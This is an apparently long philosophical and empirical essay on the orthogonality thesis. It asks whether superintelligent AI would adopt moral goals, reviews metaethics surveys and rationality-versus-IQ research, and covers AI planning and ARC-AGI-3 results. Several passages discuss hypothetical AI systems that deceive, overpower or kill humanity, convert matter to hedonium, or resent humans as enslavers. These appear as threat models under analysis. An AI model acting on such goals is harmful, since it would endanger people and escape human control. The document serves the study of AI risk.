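A paperclip maximiser would have to decide what counts as a paperclip, including whether to count plastic clips or clips too small to hold paper. It might also ask whether a piece of bent wire is still a paperclip in a world without paper. If it concluded that paperclips need people to use them, that could save us. But with no other goal to check its answer against, it could just as well choose whatever definition lets it make the most paperclips.

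Reasoning about final goals is therefore much more likely to change an AI with many loosely connected goals than one with a single precise goal. If some of those many goals are good for humans, the AI could use them to correct the others. But some might be bad, and making the goals more coherent doesn't guarantee that the AI will keep the good ones. For example, a fanatic can make his beliefs and aims more coherent by giving up his remaining sympathy for outsiders.

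### Where goals might settle

Häggström reports a picture, suggested to him by Armstrong, that covers all these possibilities. In this picture, every possible final goal is a point in a space. An AI moves through the space as it revises its goal, and it may eventually reach a point where it has no further reason to move.

If the orthogonality thesis is true, an AI that starts with almost any final goal can keep it after examining it. If there is an objective morality that every sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and obey, every AI would end up with the same final goals. It is also possible that an AI could settle on any of several goals, but not most, or that it could settle on none and would go on revising its goals forever.

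A commenter on Müller and Cannon's paper gave an example that fits the intermediate case. Perhaps a nationalist who eats meat and a universalist who is vegan could both reflect indefinitely without changing their minds, but a universalist who eats meat could not. That universalist might find that every argument for eating animals also supported favouring one's own nation, and would have to give up one position or the other. Reflection would then eliminate some combinations of goals without bringing everyone to the same one. An American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist, for example, might both become more intelligent and still each prefer their own country.

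Even if agents that changed their final goals all ended up with the same one, it need not be a moral one. Miller and colleagues describe an environment in which many AIs compete for scarce resources, have the same technology, cannot coordinate, and die if they are slightly less competitive than their neighbours. Each gains an advantage by giving up a little more of its original goal to become a better ally or a more frightening enemy. The survivors might all end up with nearly the same goal because of competition rather than insight.

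Müller said in the online discussion that he and Cannon were assuming only that reflection on goals would not have random results. Someone replied that AIs could converge, not at all randomly, on the view that humans are evil beings who have enslaved them. The assumption is reassuring only if the conclusions an AI is likely to reach are ones that humans can live with.

Häggström thinks that if an AI's final goal could settle at only a few stopping points, the main task for AI safety researchers would be to find out which of these are better for people and give the AI a starting goal that would lead to one of them. Researchers would have less freedom to choose the AI's final goal than the orthogonality thesis implies, but they might not have to specify the starting goal exactly, because any goal within a certain region would lead to the same stopping point. Near the edge of that region, though,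 a small mistake in the starting goal could lead the AI to a different one.

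## Would a superintelligence that knew what is right be moved to do it?

If every sufficiently intelligent agent discovered what is right and did it, an AI's starting goal would hardly matter. A superintelligence should be better than humans at finding flaws in moral arguments, noticing whom an action affects and applying principles to new cases, but it might still not behave well.

Dung mentions some human evidence that intelligence and moral insight go together. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany, although Werner Heisenberg is a striking exception. Most outstanding researchers soon left Germany and Austria and spoke out against Hitler, unlike much of the population. This evidence is weak, because many of those researchers, including Einstein, were Jewish and had urgent reasons to leave whatever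 their moral views. The scientists also presumably cared about other people before they reasoned about politics, and an AI might not.

### The Moral Realism Tall Order

An AI can recognise that an action violates a moral standard without adopting the standard. Häggström imagines the Go-playing AI considering whether killing all humans would break the Ten Commandments. The AI could easily work out that it would, but it would probably respond that it cares about winning at Go, not about the Ten Commandments. It would respond the same way if it discovered that killing everyone would reduce the world's total of pleasure minus suffering.

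According to Häggström, three things would have to be true before we could rely on a superintelligence to act morally. He calls the three together the "Moral Realism Tall Order".

| Condition | What could happen if it is false |
|---|---|
| Moral realism: some moral claims are objectively true, whatever anyone thinks about them | The AI has no moral truth to discover |
| Moral cognitivism: any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn these truths | The AI reasons superbly but never learns them |
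| Moral internalism: any such agent that knows these truths will act on them | The AI knows that killing is wrong and kills anyway |

(Most philosophers use "cognitivism" for a different view, that moral judgements can be true or false.)

The second condition is hard to meet. Perhaps humans can know that agony is bad only because they have felt pain. If so, a machine that felt nothing might never learn this, even if it were better than humans at physics and strategy.

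Häggström says the world would be "beautifully benign" if the Tall Order were true, because the laws of nature would guarantee that any sufficiently intelligent arrangement of matter strives against what is objectively bad. He doubts that it is true, but he admits that it would defeat most of his defence of the orthogonality thesis. He therefore gives it some probability, which lowers the risk from AI without removing it. For example, suppose you give the Tall Order a 20% chance of being true, and you think the risk of catastrophe is 10% if it is false. If a moral AI would be safe, your overall estimate should be 8%.

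### What philosophers believe

Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey, the largest survey of professional philosophers, in which 65.35% of metaethicists, who study the nature of morality, accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 25.88% anti-realism. They were more evenly divided about motivation, with 41.18% for internalism, the view that moral judgement and motivation are necessarily connected, and 44.80% for externalism, which denies this. Among philosophers as a whole, 41.01% favoured internalism and 39.33% externalism, according to PhilPapers' *Moral motivation*. The survey had no question about moral scepticism, the view that nobody can know moral truths, but Dung says this view plays only a minor role in current debates.

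Realism and internalism are each fairly popular, but the Tall Order requires both. If the same metaethicists answered both questions, between about 7% and 41% of them could accept both views. The figure would be about 27% if the views were unrelated. Dung thinks it is clear that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, which would put the figure below 27%.

An online post, *How many philosophers accept the orthogonality thesis?*, counted individual philosophers' public answers. Among those with a clear position on realism, cognitivism (in the usual sense) and internalism, about a third accepted all three. The post concluded that the other 66% accept the orthogonality thesis. But commenters pointed out that philosophers could reject the thesis for other reasons, and that many probably had only humans in mind when they answered the question about internalism. The author agreed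 and said the correct figure might be anything from 50% to 80%.

Most internalists also claim much less than the Tall Order requires. They hold that moral judgements motivate, but not that they always outweigh other motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) describes a stronger view, which J. L. Mackie found in Plato, that anyone who knows what is good will pursue it despite every contrary inclination, so philosopher-kings can be trusted with unchecked power. According to the same entry, contemporary philosophers uniformly reject the claim that moral knowledge provides overriding motivation.

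Suppose a paperclip maximiser judges that killing is wrong, and this makes it as reluctant to kill everyone as it would be to lose a billion paperclips. It will still kill everyone if that lets it make a trillion more. Internalism is true of this AI, since its moral judgement motivates it, but the motivation is too weak to prevent the killing.

Another online post, *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, argues only that superintelligent agents are likely to be moral if there are moral truths, though exceptions are possible. The argument is that intelligent agents tend to have true beliefs, so they should tend to have true moral beliefs, and believing that something is wrong is a good reason and motive for not doing it. One commenter objected that these tendencies may be weak and that other factors may oppose them. Perhaps an agent of unlimited intelligence would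 find the moral truths and accept them as goals, but an AI might need far less intelligence than that to disempower humanity.

### Knowing what is right without caring

Dung has two replies to people who expect a superintelligence to be moral. One is that they misread the orthogonality thesis, which says that intelligence is independent of final goals, not of moral reasoning. A paperclip maximiser could be the best in the world at answering the question "What ought I to do?" and could write excellent ethics papers. Because of goal-content integrity, it would still normally have no reason to adopt the goals its papers recommended. (The philosopher Peter Railton suggests that AI systems might have to learn moral and other abilities together, but that is a question about training.)

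This is a good reply to anyone who infers good behaviour directly from good reasoning, but not to internalists, who think a sincere moral judgement brings some motivation with it.

Dung's other reply is for internalists. Many of them accept only a conditional version of internalism, on which moral judgements motivate people who meet some condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational. A superintelligence might be neither. Dung makes his task harder by assuming a strong version, on which sincere moral judgements necessarily motivate everyone.

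He then considers amoralists, people who understand moral theory very well but feel no motivation to follow it. An amoralist might be a professor of moral philosophy who gives others excellent advice. Psychopaths might be real examples. Strong internalists don't usually deny that such professors could exist, only that they sincerely judge anything to be wrong. The philosopher R. M. Hare suggested that people sometimes use "ought" as if in inverted commas, to report what others consider obligatory. An amoralist may use all moral words this way.

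In the same way, strong internalism doesn't rule out a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. It only implies that the superintelligence's moral judgement was not sincere, which Dung says is "not comforting."

Other work suggests that the argument over amoralists is partly about words. Strandberg and Björklund found in *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?* that ordinary people's intuitions give surprisingly little support to the best-known versions of internalism. *In the Thick of Moral Motivation* calls the choice between internalism and externalism a false dichotomy that arises because people have two notions of belief, "thick" and "thin". If thin belief only means taking something to be true, while thick belief also means caring about it, an AI might have only a thin belief that killing is wrong. It would be just as dangerous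 whether or not philosophers called that a belief.

### When understanding itself motivates

Dung's reply about amoralists assumes that whatever stops them from making sincere moral judgements is unrelated to their intelligence, which some philosophers would dispute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John McDowell and Margaret Little hold that a virtuous person has a complete conception of a situation, informed by a wider understanding of how to live, and that moral beliefs of this kind necessarily motivate. On this view, someone who isn't moved has failed to understand something.

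For example, two people might notice a recently bereaved colleague eating alone. Both know that he is sad and would like company. One sits with him, and the other walks past. On this view, the person who walks past has missed something about the situation, even if she could describe it perfectly.

If McDowell and Little are right, a superintelligence that calls killing wrong but kills anyway has a cognitive defect. Müller and Cannon could then say that it isn't superintelligent in the general sense, because it fails to understand an important domain. Dung's reply doesn't work against this kind of internalism, since the AI's lack of motivation would also be a lack of intelligence.

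But the defect would protect people only if it made the AI worse at something besides being moral. Suppose the AI can predict exactly what a virtuous person would notice, say and do, even in unfamiliar situations. Then no gap in its understanding would prevent it from deceiving or overpowering people. It would be just as dangerous if we refused to call it superintelligent.

Alternatively, perhaps no one can predict what a virtuous person would notice without sharing that person's concern for others. An uncaring AI would then make mistakes about people that a caring one would avoid, and those mistakes might give people a chance to stop it. This would be a much better reason for optimism, but it is a claim about how minds work, so the definition of moral judgement can't establish it. Skilled con artists are some evidence against it.

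### Intelligence without full rationality

Bostrom replied to internalists that an agent could plan flawlessly without being fully rational, or without some faculty needed to understand moral facts.

The man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays can still plan well. If Parfit is right, he ignores a reason that any fully rational person would recognise, which is that agony is just as bad on a Tuesday. But he can book all his painful dental treatment for Tuesdays, compare prices and arrange transport home. A paperclip maximiser might likewise ignore the wrongness of killing and still run its factories well. Conditional internalists could agree, if they think that moral judgements motivate only practically rational agents.

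Bostrom made a similar point about Hume's theory that beliefs can't motivate anyone without a desire. The theory would support the orthogonality thesis, because learning moral truths would not by itself give an AI new motives. But the thesis could survive even if Hume was wrong:

- An agent might have other desires strong enough to override any motivation that came from its beliefs, as in the example of the trillion paperclips.
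- An agent might become as intelligent as you like without acquiring the beliefs that motivate.
- A machine might be so unlike a human that it has nothing corresponding to beliefs and desires, and its designers might be able to make it pursue any goal.

Separating intelligence from full rationality saves the orthogonality thesis, but only by narrowing "intelligence" to planning skill, and Müller and Cannon question that narrowing. An agent far better than humans in virtually *every* domain might not be able to have just any goal, because understanding moral facts may be one of those domains.

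Bostrom could answer that "virtually all domains" allows for an exception, so an agent that outperformed humans at everything except understanding moral facts might still count as superintelligent. This answer works only if such a large gap in understanding would leave the agent's other abilities intact. Parfit's example of the man with a strange attitude to Tuesdays can't show that it would, because the attitude affects only one day of the week and Parfit stipulated that the man is otherwise normal.

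### Two attempted repairs

Müller and Cannon consider whether an extra assumption could repair the standard argument while keeping the broad notion of intelligence. One candidate is relativism, the assumption that any goal is as good as any other. They complain that nobody who warns of existential risk has stated and justified this assumption. They also object that relativists couldn't discuss whether extinction would be bad.

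To support his claim that this objection is a straw man, Häggström cites the philosopher Simon Blackburn. Blackburn is an expressivist, which roughly means he thinks moral statements express attitudes rather than describe moral facts. He says he is as certain as any moral realist that stomping on babies is wrong, but he thinks realists who insist that this is *true* are often adding little more than emphasis.

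The complaint is fair. Blackburn rejects moral realism, but he doesn't think all goals are equally good, and he can argue with people who have bad ones. Someone who warns about AI can likewise condemn the paperclip maximiser's goal and try to persuade other people that it is terrible, while expecting the maximiser to be unmoved. Müller and Cannon are still right that anyone who relies on there being no motivating moral truths should say so, as Häggström does when he admits that the Tall Order would undermine his argument.

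The other assumption is that a superintelligence could have moral insight without moral motivation. Müller and Cannon compare this to weakness of will, in which people know what is right but aren't motivated to do it. Kant thought that greater rationality brings better moral insight and motivation, while Hume denied this. Müller and Cannon ask whether insight without motivation is possible, whether a superintelligent AI could lack motivation, and whether such an AI would be dangerous.

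Their last two questions are less of a problem than they seem. An AI with no motivation at all would presumably do nothing, but the paperclip maximiser has a very strong motive to make paperclips and lacks only a moral one. Weakness of will is also a poor comparison, because a weak-willed person usually wants to do the right thing but gives in to temptation, whereas an amoralist has no such wish.

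Müller and Cannon add that anyone who makes this assumption no longer needs the orthogonality thesis. That may be an advantage, because if a generally superintelligent AI could know what is right and not care, it could have a harmful goal, whether or not it could have almost any goal. "Intelligence" could then keep its broad meaning throughout the argument. But defenders would have to show that McDowell and Little are wrong about understanding, or that the motivation understanding brings could be too weak to matter, because they couldn't avoid the issue by defining intelligence as skill at planning.

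### If morality did not favour human survival

Even if the Tall Order is true, a superintelligence that always did the right thing might not keep humans alive. One commenter on *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* suggested that if our moral beliefs are wrong, the correct ones could look almost arbitrary to us. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, for example in an evolutionary framework. They don't advocate this view, and they note that extinction might not involve harming anyone. They say that people who warn of existential risk from AI do not hold that extinction would be sad but ethically right.

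Häggström replies that a passage in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* comes very close to that position. Bostrom considers the possibility that hedonistic utilitarianism is objectively true, which would make the right action whatever produces the most pleasure minus pain. A superintelligence would then have strong moral reasons to turn as much matter as possible into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are far less efficient, so it would kill us all and turn our matter into hedonium.

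Bostrom suggested a compromise in which almost all of the accessible universe becomes hedonium but humans and other animals keep the Milky Way. That would still leave a hundred billion galaxies for hedonium, so the sacrifice would be proportionally tiny.

However, people could arrange this compromise only if the Tall Order were false. They might then be able to choose the AI's values and include the exception for the Milky Way. An AI that inevitably did what hedonistic utilitarianism required would convert the Milky Way too, because hedonium would contain more pleasure than the civilisations it replaced.

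## Do planning ability and general intelligence come apart in people and in machines?

Researchers can test people and existing AI systems, though not a superintelligence, to see whether skill at finding means to a goal goes together with broad ability. The results show how closely the two are linked in the minds that exist so far, but they can't settle what is possible in principle.

### What g measures and what it leaves out

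More than a century ago, the psychologist Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even if the tests look unrelated. He attributed this to a general factor, which psychologists call g.

Psychologists measure such links with correlations, which run from −1 through 0 (no link) to 1 (a perfect link). If two tests have only g in common, the correlation between them is the product of their correlations with g. Three tests that correlate with g at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 should therefore correlate with each other at 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. In practice, psychologists do the reverse and estimate g from the correlations between tests.

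This pattern doesn't prove that the brain has one general ability. Suppose a mind had nine small, unrelated abilities that matter equally, and one test drew on the first six while another drew on the last six. The tests would share three abilities and so correlate at 0.5, although none of the abilities is general. g describes how people differ from one another, and it doesn't establish how any one mind works.

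Psychologists rarely find a mental process that is independent of g, as Stanovich and West (2014) point out in *What intelligence tests miss*. They argue that IQ tests omit a part of thinking itself, which they call rationality, whereas critics usually complain that the tests omit things like empathy, morality and motivation. Rationality has an epistemic part, which is holding beliefs that fit the evidence, and an instrumental part, which is acting appropriately given one's goals and beliefs.

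Instrumental rationality is close to what Bostrom meant by intelligence in 2012, so these studies are the nearest psychology has come to comparing general intelligence with skill at planning toward a goal. But an IQ score is only a rough measure of general intelligence. IQ tests don't measure the social skills that Bostrom included in superintelligence, or the ability to reflect on goals that Müller and Cannon expect it to have.

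### High scores and poor decisions

A bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 pence, but many people answer 10 pence, which would make the bat £1.10 and the total £1.20. The psychologist Shane Frederick found that large numbers of students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard got this wrong.

In another of Stanovich and West's examples, a virus infects one person in 1,000. A test detects every infection but also gives a false positive for 5% of uninfected people. Most people who hear that a randomly chosen person has tested positive think the chance of infection is about 95%. But out of 1,000 people, one has the virus and about 50 others test positive, so the chance is about 2%.

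Stanovich and West report that scores on tasks of this general kind, which involve probability and scientific reasoning, correlate with intelligence at roughly 0.20 to 0.35. These correlations are weak. If scores follow the usual bell curve and you pick two people at random, the more intelligent one will also do better on the reasoning task about 56% of the time at a correlation of 0.20 and 61% of the time at 0.35, compared with 50% by chance.

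Stanovich et al. (2013) reviewed research on myside bias, the tendency to evaluate evidence and arguments in favour of what one already believes, and found that its size had very little relation to intelligence. In one task, people gave more arguments for their own position than against it, and this imbalance was just as large in people with greater cognitive ability.

Across seven studies, *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (Stanovich and West, 2008) also found no correlation between cognitive ability and many well-known biases. One was the framing effect, in which people choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. To study it, researchers might tell one group that a treatment saves 90% of patients and another that 10% of patients die, then check whether the groups' choices differ less among people with high ability scores.

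Stanovich and West limit this claim to studies in which each person sees only one version. Someone who saw both could notice that they are equivalent. Intelligent people may be better at correcting an inconsistency once they see it, but no better at suspecting that there is one.

The correlations of 0.20 to 0.35 probably understate the link, partly because many of the participants were university students, whose abilities vary less than those of the whole population. A short reasoning task is also a noisy measure, and noise weakens correlations. The expected observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities, where a reliability of 1 means no noise. For example, if the true correlation is 0.54, the intelligence test has a reliability of 0.8 and the reasoning task has one of 0.4, the observed correlation will be 0.54 ×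 √(0.8 × 0.4), or about 0.31. Stanovich and West accept that such corrections are needed, but say that a person's intelligence and rationality can still differ widely after them.

I chose the correlation of 0.54 from Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, because their method reduces the problem of noise. They gave 331 people of widely varying ability several tests of rationality and several of intelligence, and compared only what the tests of each kind had in common. At 0.54, the more intelligent of two people is also the more rational about 68% of the time. They also found that not all of the rationality tests shared a common ability, so "rationality" may be several things.

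Stanovich and West later worked with colleagues to develop the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking, which has 20 subtests. According to *notes on the rationality quotient toward a test of rational thinking* (2017), a much shorter version with only probability, statistics and scientific reasoning correlated at 0.88 with the full test, so those parts alone predict the total score well. The total score correlated at 0.695 with a composite of three short verbal tests. This is even higher than the earlier figure, and surprisingly high for a test of something that intelligence tests are supposed to miss. Timothy Bates apparently went further in a twin study, concluding that rationality is not a separate ability at all, according to the forum post *Study suggests that "rationality" can be used to measure one's cognitive ability*.

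The strength of the link therefore depends heavily on which errors researchers count. It is close to zero when they count biases that people don't notice, and strong when they combine scores from many tests of probability and scientific reasoning. Burgoyne and colleagues' figure seems the best single estimate for this purpose, because they focused on instrumental rationality and tested people with a wide range of ability. But it rests on four kinds of puzzle, and solving a puzzle about probability is not the same as planning a long series of actions.

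One explanation for the gap is that rationality tests measure a disposition as well as an ability. Almost any student can work out the price of the ball, but some don't check their answer. Müller and Cannon's opponents need a similar distinction if they say that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals but wouldn't. The human evidence makes that distinction more plausible, though it concerns checking arithmetic rather than reflecting on goals.

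### Patients who could not organise errands

Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess tested planning more directly. In 1991 they described three patients with injuries to the frontal lobes, behind the forehead, who had good IQ scores but could not organise everyday errands. In one test, the patient had 15 minutes to divide among six tasks and could switch between them at any time, subject to a few rules. In the other, the patient had to complete a list of activities on a shopping street. All three did very badly, although they generally did well on the standard tests that doctors use to detect frontal damage (Smith, Pinasco and colleagues, 2022, *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions*).

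This looks like general intelligence without planning ability. The neuroscientist John Duncan has argued that IQ scores can hide some of the damage. Intelligence tests measure both fluid intelligence (the ability to solve new problems) and crystallised intelligence (acquired knowledge and skill). A patient who has lost some fluid intelligence could still get a good overall score by knowing a lot of words. According to *Binet's Error*, Duncan thinks the frontal lobes set up a hierarchy of goals for a task, keep those goals active and monitor progress towards them. On this view, fluid intelligence and the control of goal-directed behaviour are much the same thing.

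Duncan also studied "goal neglect", which occurs in patients with frontal damage. In his test, people watch a rapid series of letters and digits and must read out only the letters on one side, until a cue tells them to switch sides. Patients can understand and remember the instructions and still fail to follow them. They stop acting on the goal without having reflected on it and decided that the task is pointless.

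Duncan's account works well for some standard tests, such as the Wisconsin card-sorting test, in which people have to discover a sorting rule that changes without warning. In *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia*, Roca, Manes and colleagues (2014) report from their earlier studies that lower fluid intelligence entirely explains why frontal patients do worse on this test.

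Other researchers disagree about verbal fluency, which is tested by asking people to list as many words as they can that begin with a given letter. *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory* compared patients with frontal lobe damage to healthy people, a little over 80 people in all. The patients scored 0.46 standard deviations lower in fluid intelligence and 1.30 lower in verbal fluency, and the difference in fluency remained after the researchers adjusted for fluid intelligence. *Fluency and rule breaking behaviour in the frontal cortex* also concludes that fluency is not just fluid intelligence.

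Duncan and his colleagues found that performance on errands is even harder for his account to explain. Smith, Duncan and colleagues tested 32 patients with damage in various parts of the brain and 30 people without brain damage. In their "Hotel" test, people had to divide nine minutes equally among three sorting jobs, using a clock that faced away from them. Another test asked for decisions in short stories about everyday situations. A third measured how much longer people took to switch tasks after a long run of the same task than after a short one.

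| Measure | Patients' average | Controls' average | Correlation with fluid intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence (IQ scale) | 96 | 107 | |
| Hotel: total seconds away from an equal division | 335 | 158 | −0.34 |
| Everyday decisions: wrong answers | 17% | 12% | −0.26 |
| Everyday decisions: seconds per correct answer | 10.5 | 7.0 | −0.41 |
| Changing tasks: extra seconds after a long run | 0.66 | 0.00 | −0.10 |

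People with higher fluid intelligence tended to do better on the Hotel test and to make everyday decisions faster. But the patients still did significantly worse on every measure in the table after Smith and colleagues adjusted for fluid intelligence. So fluid intelligence explains only part of the trouble patients have with such tasks.

Performance on the three tests was also nearly unrelated. A patient who managed time badly in the Hotel test was not much more likely to make bad decisions in the stories. The patients with the worst results had damage in many different places. Smith and colleagues suggest that complex tasks combine many mental processes, and that a fault in any of them can spoil the result. If so, planning may not be a single human ability that can be compared with general intelligence.

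The sample was small and varied, so the study could have missed a modest link between the tests. These patients also provide only limited evidence about the paperclip maximiser, because they reason well but have trouble pursuing their goals. Müller and Cannon's opponents need an example of the reverse, an agent that pursues a goal brilliantly in every domain but never questions it, and nobody claims to have found a patient like that.

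### AlphaZero and other planners

Machines that plan very well but lack broad abilities are easy to find. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, searches through possible continuations before each move. A neural network picks out moves worth examining and estimates who is winning, so the program doesn't have to follow every line to the end. The network learned to do this by playing against itself, given only the rules.

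The same method produced superhuman players of chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so each network could play only one, even though the training method was fairly general.

Classical planning programs, which AI researchers have developed for decades, are broader in one way, since they accept any goal that the user can write down in their language. The user gives the program a formal description of a starting situation, a goal and the available actions, including what each action requires and changes. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) gives the example of a package that has to get from Paris to London. The available actions are loading it onto a truck, driving between connected cities and unloading it. If the goal were to take the package back to Paris, the program would search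 for a plan in the same way. This is instrumental intelligence in a very pure form. But the program works only with what the user described, so it can't plan to post the package unless the user included posting as an action.

Early language models could discuss almost any subject, but several studies concluded that they couldn't plan. Much of this research used PlanBench, a set of test problems that includes puzzles about stacking blocks. These puzzles have at most five blocks, and none needs more than 16 steps.

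Corrêa and colleagues used much harder problems, some with up to 477 blocks. They wrote 45 new problems in each of eight domains, 360 in all, so that models couldn't have memorised the answers. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. For comparison, Corrêa and colleagues ran three classical planners, including two winners from the 2023 International Planning Competition, for up to 30 minutes per problem.

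They also disguised each problem by replacing the names of all objects, actions and relations with random strings. "Drive the truck to London" might become "xq7 the b41 to rr9". This makes no difference to a classical planner, which doesn't use the meanings of words, but a model that relies on what it has read about trucks should do much worse.

| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with disguised names | Change |
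|---|---|---|---|
| Scorpion Maidu (best classical planner) | 234 | 234 | none |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | none |

In the revised version of the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released in 2026, beat the best planner on problems with ordinary names and nearly matched it on problems with disguised ones. Claims that language models can't plan are therefore out of date, at least for problems where any valid plan is acceptable. Classical planners are still clearly better at finding the shortest plan, and they use far less energy.

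Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that, even with the names disguised, it often recognised four of the eight domains from their structure, including a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid. With the disguise, it lost seven problems out of 141 (5%) in the four domains it never recognised and a net seven out of 104 (7%) in the other four. If its success came only from remembering the domains, it should have lost the most where it never recognised them, so memory may have helped but can't be the whole explanation.

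Scorpion Maidu plans well but can't hold a conversation, while GPT-4.1 converses well but solved none of the disguised problems. Neuropsychologists call this pattern, in which each of two abilities occurs without the other, a double dissociation. It is better evidence that the abilities are separate than a loss on one side only, which might just mean that one test is harder. Someone could reasonably object that GPT-4.1 was never generally intelligent, since it couldn't plan. That objection makes planning part of general intelligence by definition, but even then, Scorpion Maidu can plan without being generally intelligent.

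Gemini 3.1 Pro now combines both abilities in one system. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4.1 probably came from training specifically on reasoning problems. If they are right, developers had to train for planning skill because broad knowledge alone did not produce it.

### Games with no stated goal

Planning benchmarks state the goal and the available actions, so they don't test the ability to work out what the problem is. Müller and Cannon illustrated this part of intelligence with a general who must keep doing so. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test that comes closer to measuring it. The test continues the ARC puzzles, which grew out of Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning.

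ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 simple video games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Players can press a few keys or select a cell, but nobody tells them what the keys do or how to win. They have to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and achieve it, over several increasingly hard levels. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed on their first encounter.

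The score depends on how efficiently a system plays. For each level, the foundation divides the number of actions a good but not exceptional human needed by the number the AI needed, and squares the result. An AI that needs twice as many actions gets 25% for the level. Later levels count for more. The foundation stops an AI that has used about five times as many actions as a typical human, so a completed level scores at least roughly 4%.

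When the test came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 0.40%, GPT-5.4 got 0.20% and Grok 4.20 got 0.10%. Slowness alone does not explain the low scores. If every completed level is worth at least 4%, Opus 4.6 completed at most about an eighth of the material. Gemini 3.1 Pro had beaten the best classical planner, but it could do almost nothing when it had to discover the rules and the goal for itself. In the spring of 2026, a model could clearly be good at planning toward a stated goal and still be very poor at working out what the goal was.

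The gap did not last long. In July, the foundation's post *Claude Opus 5* reported a score of 30.16% for that model. In September, its post *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with a standard "harness", the software that passes information between a model and the game. Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with another harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view.

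ARC Prize Foundation had already seen a harness that researchers built by hand raise Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% in a version of one public game. In another game, the model scored 0.0% with and without the harness. The foundation concluded that this sort of help works on games like those its builders have seen but doesn't carry over to new ones. This is a weaker objection to Astra's 99.9%, which comes from games that the foundation keeps private. But the 37-point difference between Astra's two scores suggests that the ability to explore and plan comes partly from the model and partly from the software around it. Worries about what AI might do should focus on the combination, because the model and the software act together.

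Some of the improvement might also come from practice. The foundation believes that developers had trained their models, deliberately or not, on many puzzles resembling its two earlier tests. Gemini 3 used the correct number for each colour in those puzzles, although the prompt had not mentioned the numbering. The foundation therefore made the private games of ARC-AGI-3 different from the 25 public ones, and it doesn't report scores on the public set.

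Another reason to ignore public scores is that success on the public games doesn't prove intelligent exploration. *Explore Before You Solve* (Liew, 2026) examined all 25 games and found that crude strategies could reach a win in every one. A single blind action was enough in ten games, and repeating one action up to 200 times was enough in eight. It is unclear how much of each game these strategies complete, because the foundation deliberately made the first levels easy and Liew's random player scored zero.

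ARC-AGI-3 tests what the foundation calls "goal-setting", which is different from the reflection on goals that Müller and Cannon have in mind. The foundation tells each model in the prompt that its goal is to win, and the model has to find out what winning consists of. It doesn't have to consider whether winning is worthwhile, and it would get a lower score if it decided to do something else. Astra's results show that one system can change its frame well enough to discover an unstated goal and then plan efficiently to achieve it, but they aren't evidence that it would question the goal.

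### Can one number describe an AI system?

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number, much as g summarises a person's results on many mental tests. Such an index is based on the assumption that models differ mainly in one general ability and benchmarks mainly in difficulty. If these were the only differences, a model that did better than another on one benchmark would never do worse on a different one, except by chance.

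Corrêa and colleagues' results fit the assumption surprisingly well for some language models. When the problems used ordinary names, in each of the eight domains Gemini 3.1 Pro did at least as well as GPT-5, GPT-5 did better than DeepSeek-R1, and DeepSeek-R1 did better than GPT-4.1. A single score for each model would predict all of these comparisons. It would be less useful for comparing DeepSeek-R1 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, because they solved similar numbers of problems (157 and 161) but were good at different ones.

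The assumption fails when we add a classical planner. Here are Scorpion Maidu's and Gemini 3.1 Pro's results, out of 45 problems in each domain:

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Childsnack | 23 | 44 |
| Spanner | 30 | 45 |
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 |
| Floortile | 21 | 25 |
| Transport | 33 | 30 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 |
| Miconic | 45 | 36 |
| Rovers | 31 | 16 |

Each system wins in four domains, often by a wide margin. No single measure of planning ability could explain this split, even though all the domains are planning problems of the same formal kind. If we also tested both systems on conversation, where Scorpion Maidu would score zero, a single measure would be even less informative.

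Whether one factor explains most results depends on which systems researchers compare. Language models have similar designs and training, and newer ones are usually trained better and with more computing power, so their abilities tend to rise together. Similarly, a researcher who tested children aged 5 to 15 would find that taller children know more words. That correlation would be real and useful for prediction, but it would come from age and wouldn't show that height and vocabulary are the same thing.

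If companies keep building broad models and training them to reason, the next system that plans much better will probably be better at most other things too. An index based on past language models is a reasonable guide to such systems, but a poor guide to one with a new design or one that developers train much harder on some abilities than on others.

A low correlation between two abilities is more informative than a high one because, if the tests are reliable, it shows that the abilities can vary separately. Even a perfect correlation across every system ever built would not make the two concepts the same. AlphaZero alone is enough to show that planning skill and breadth can vary separately.

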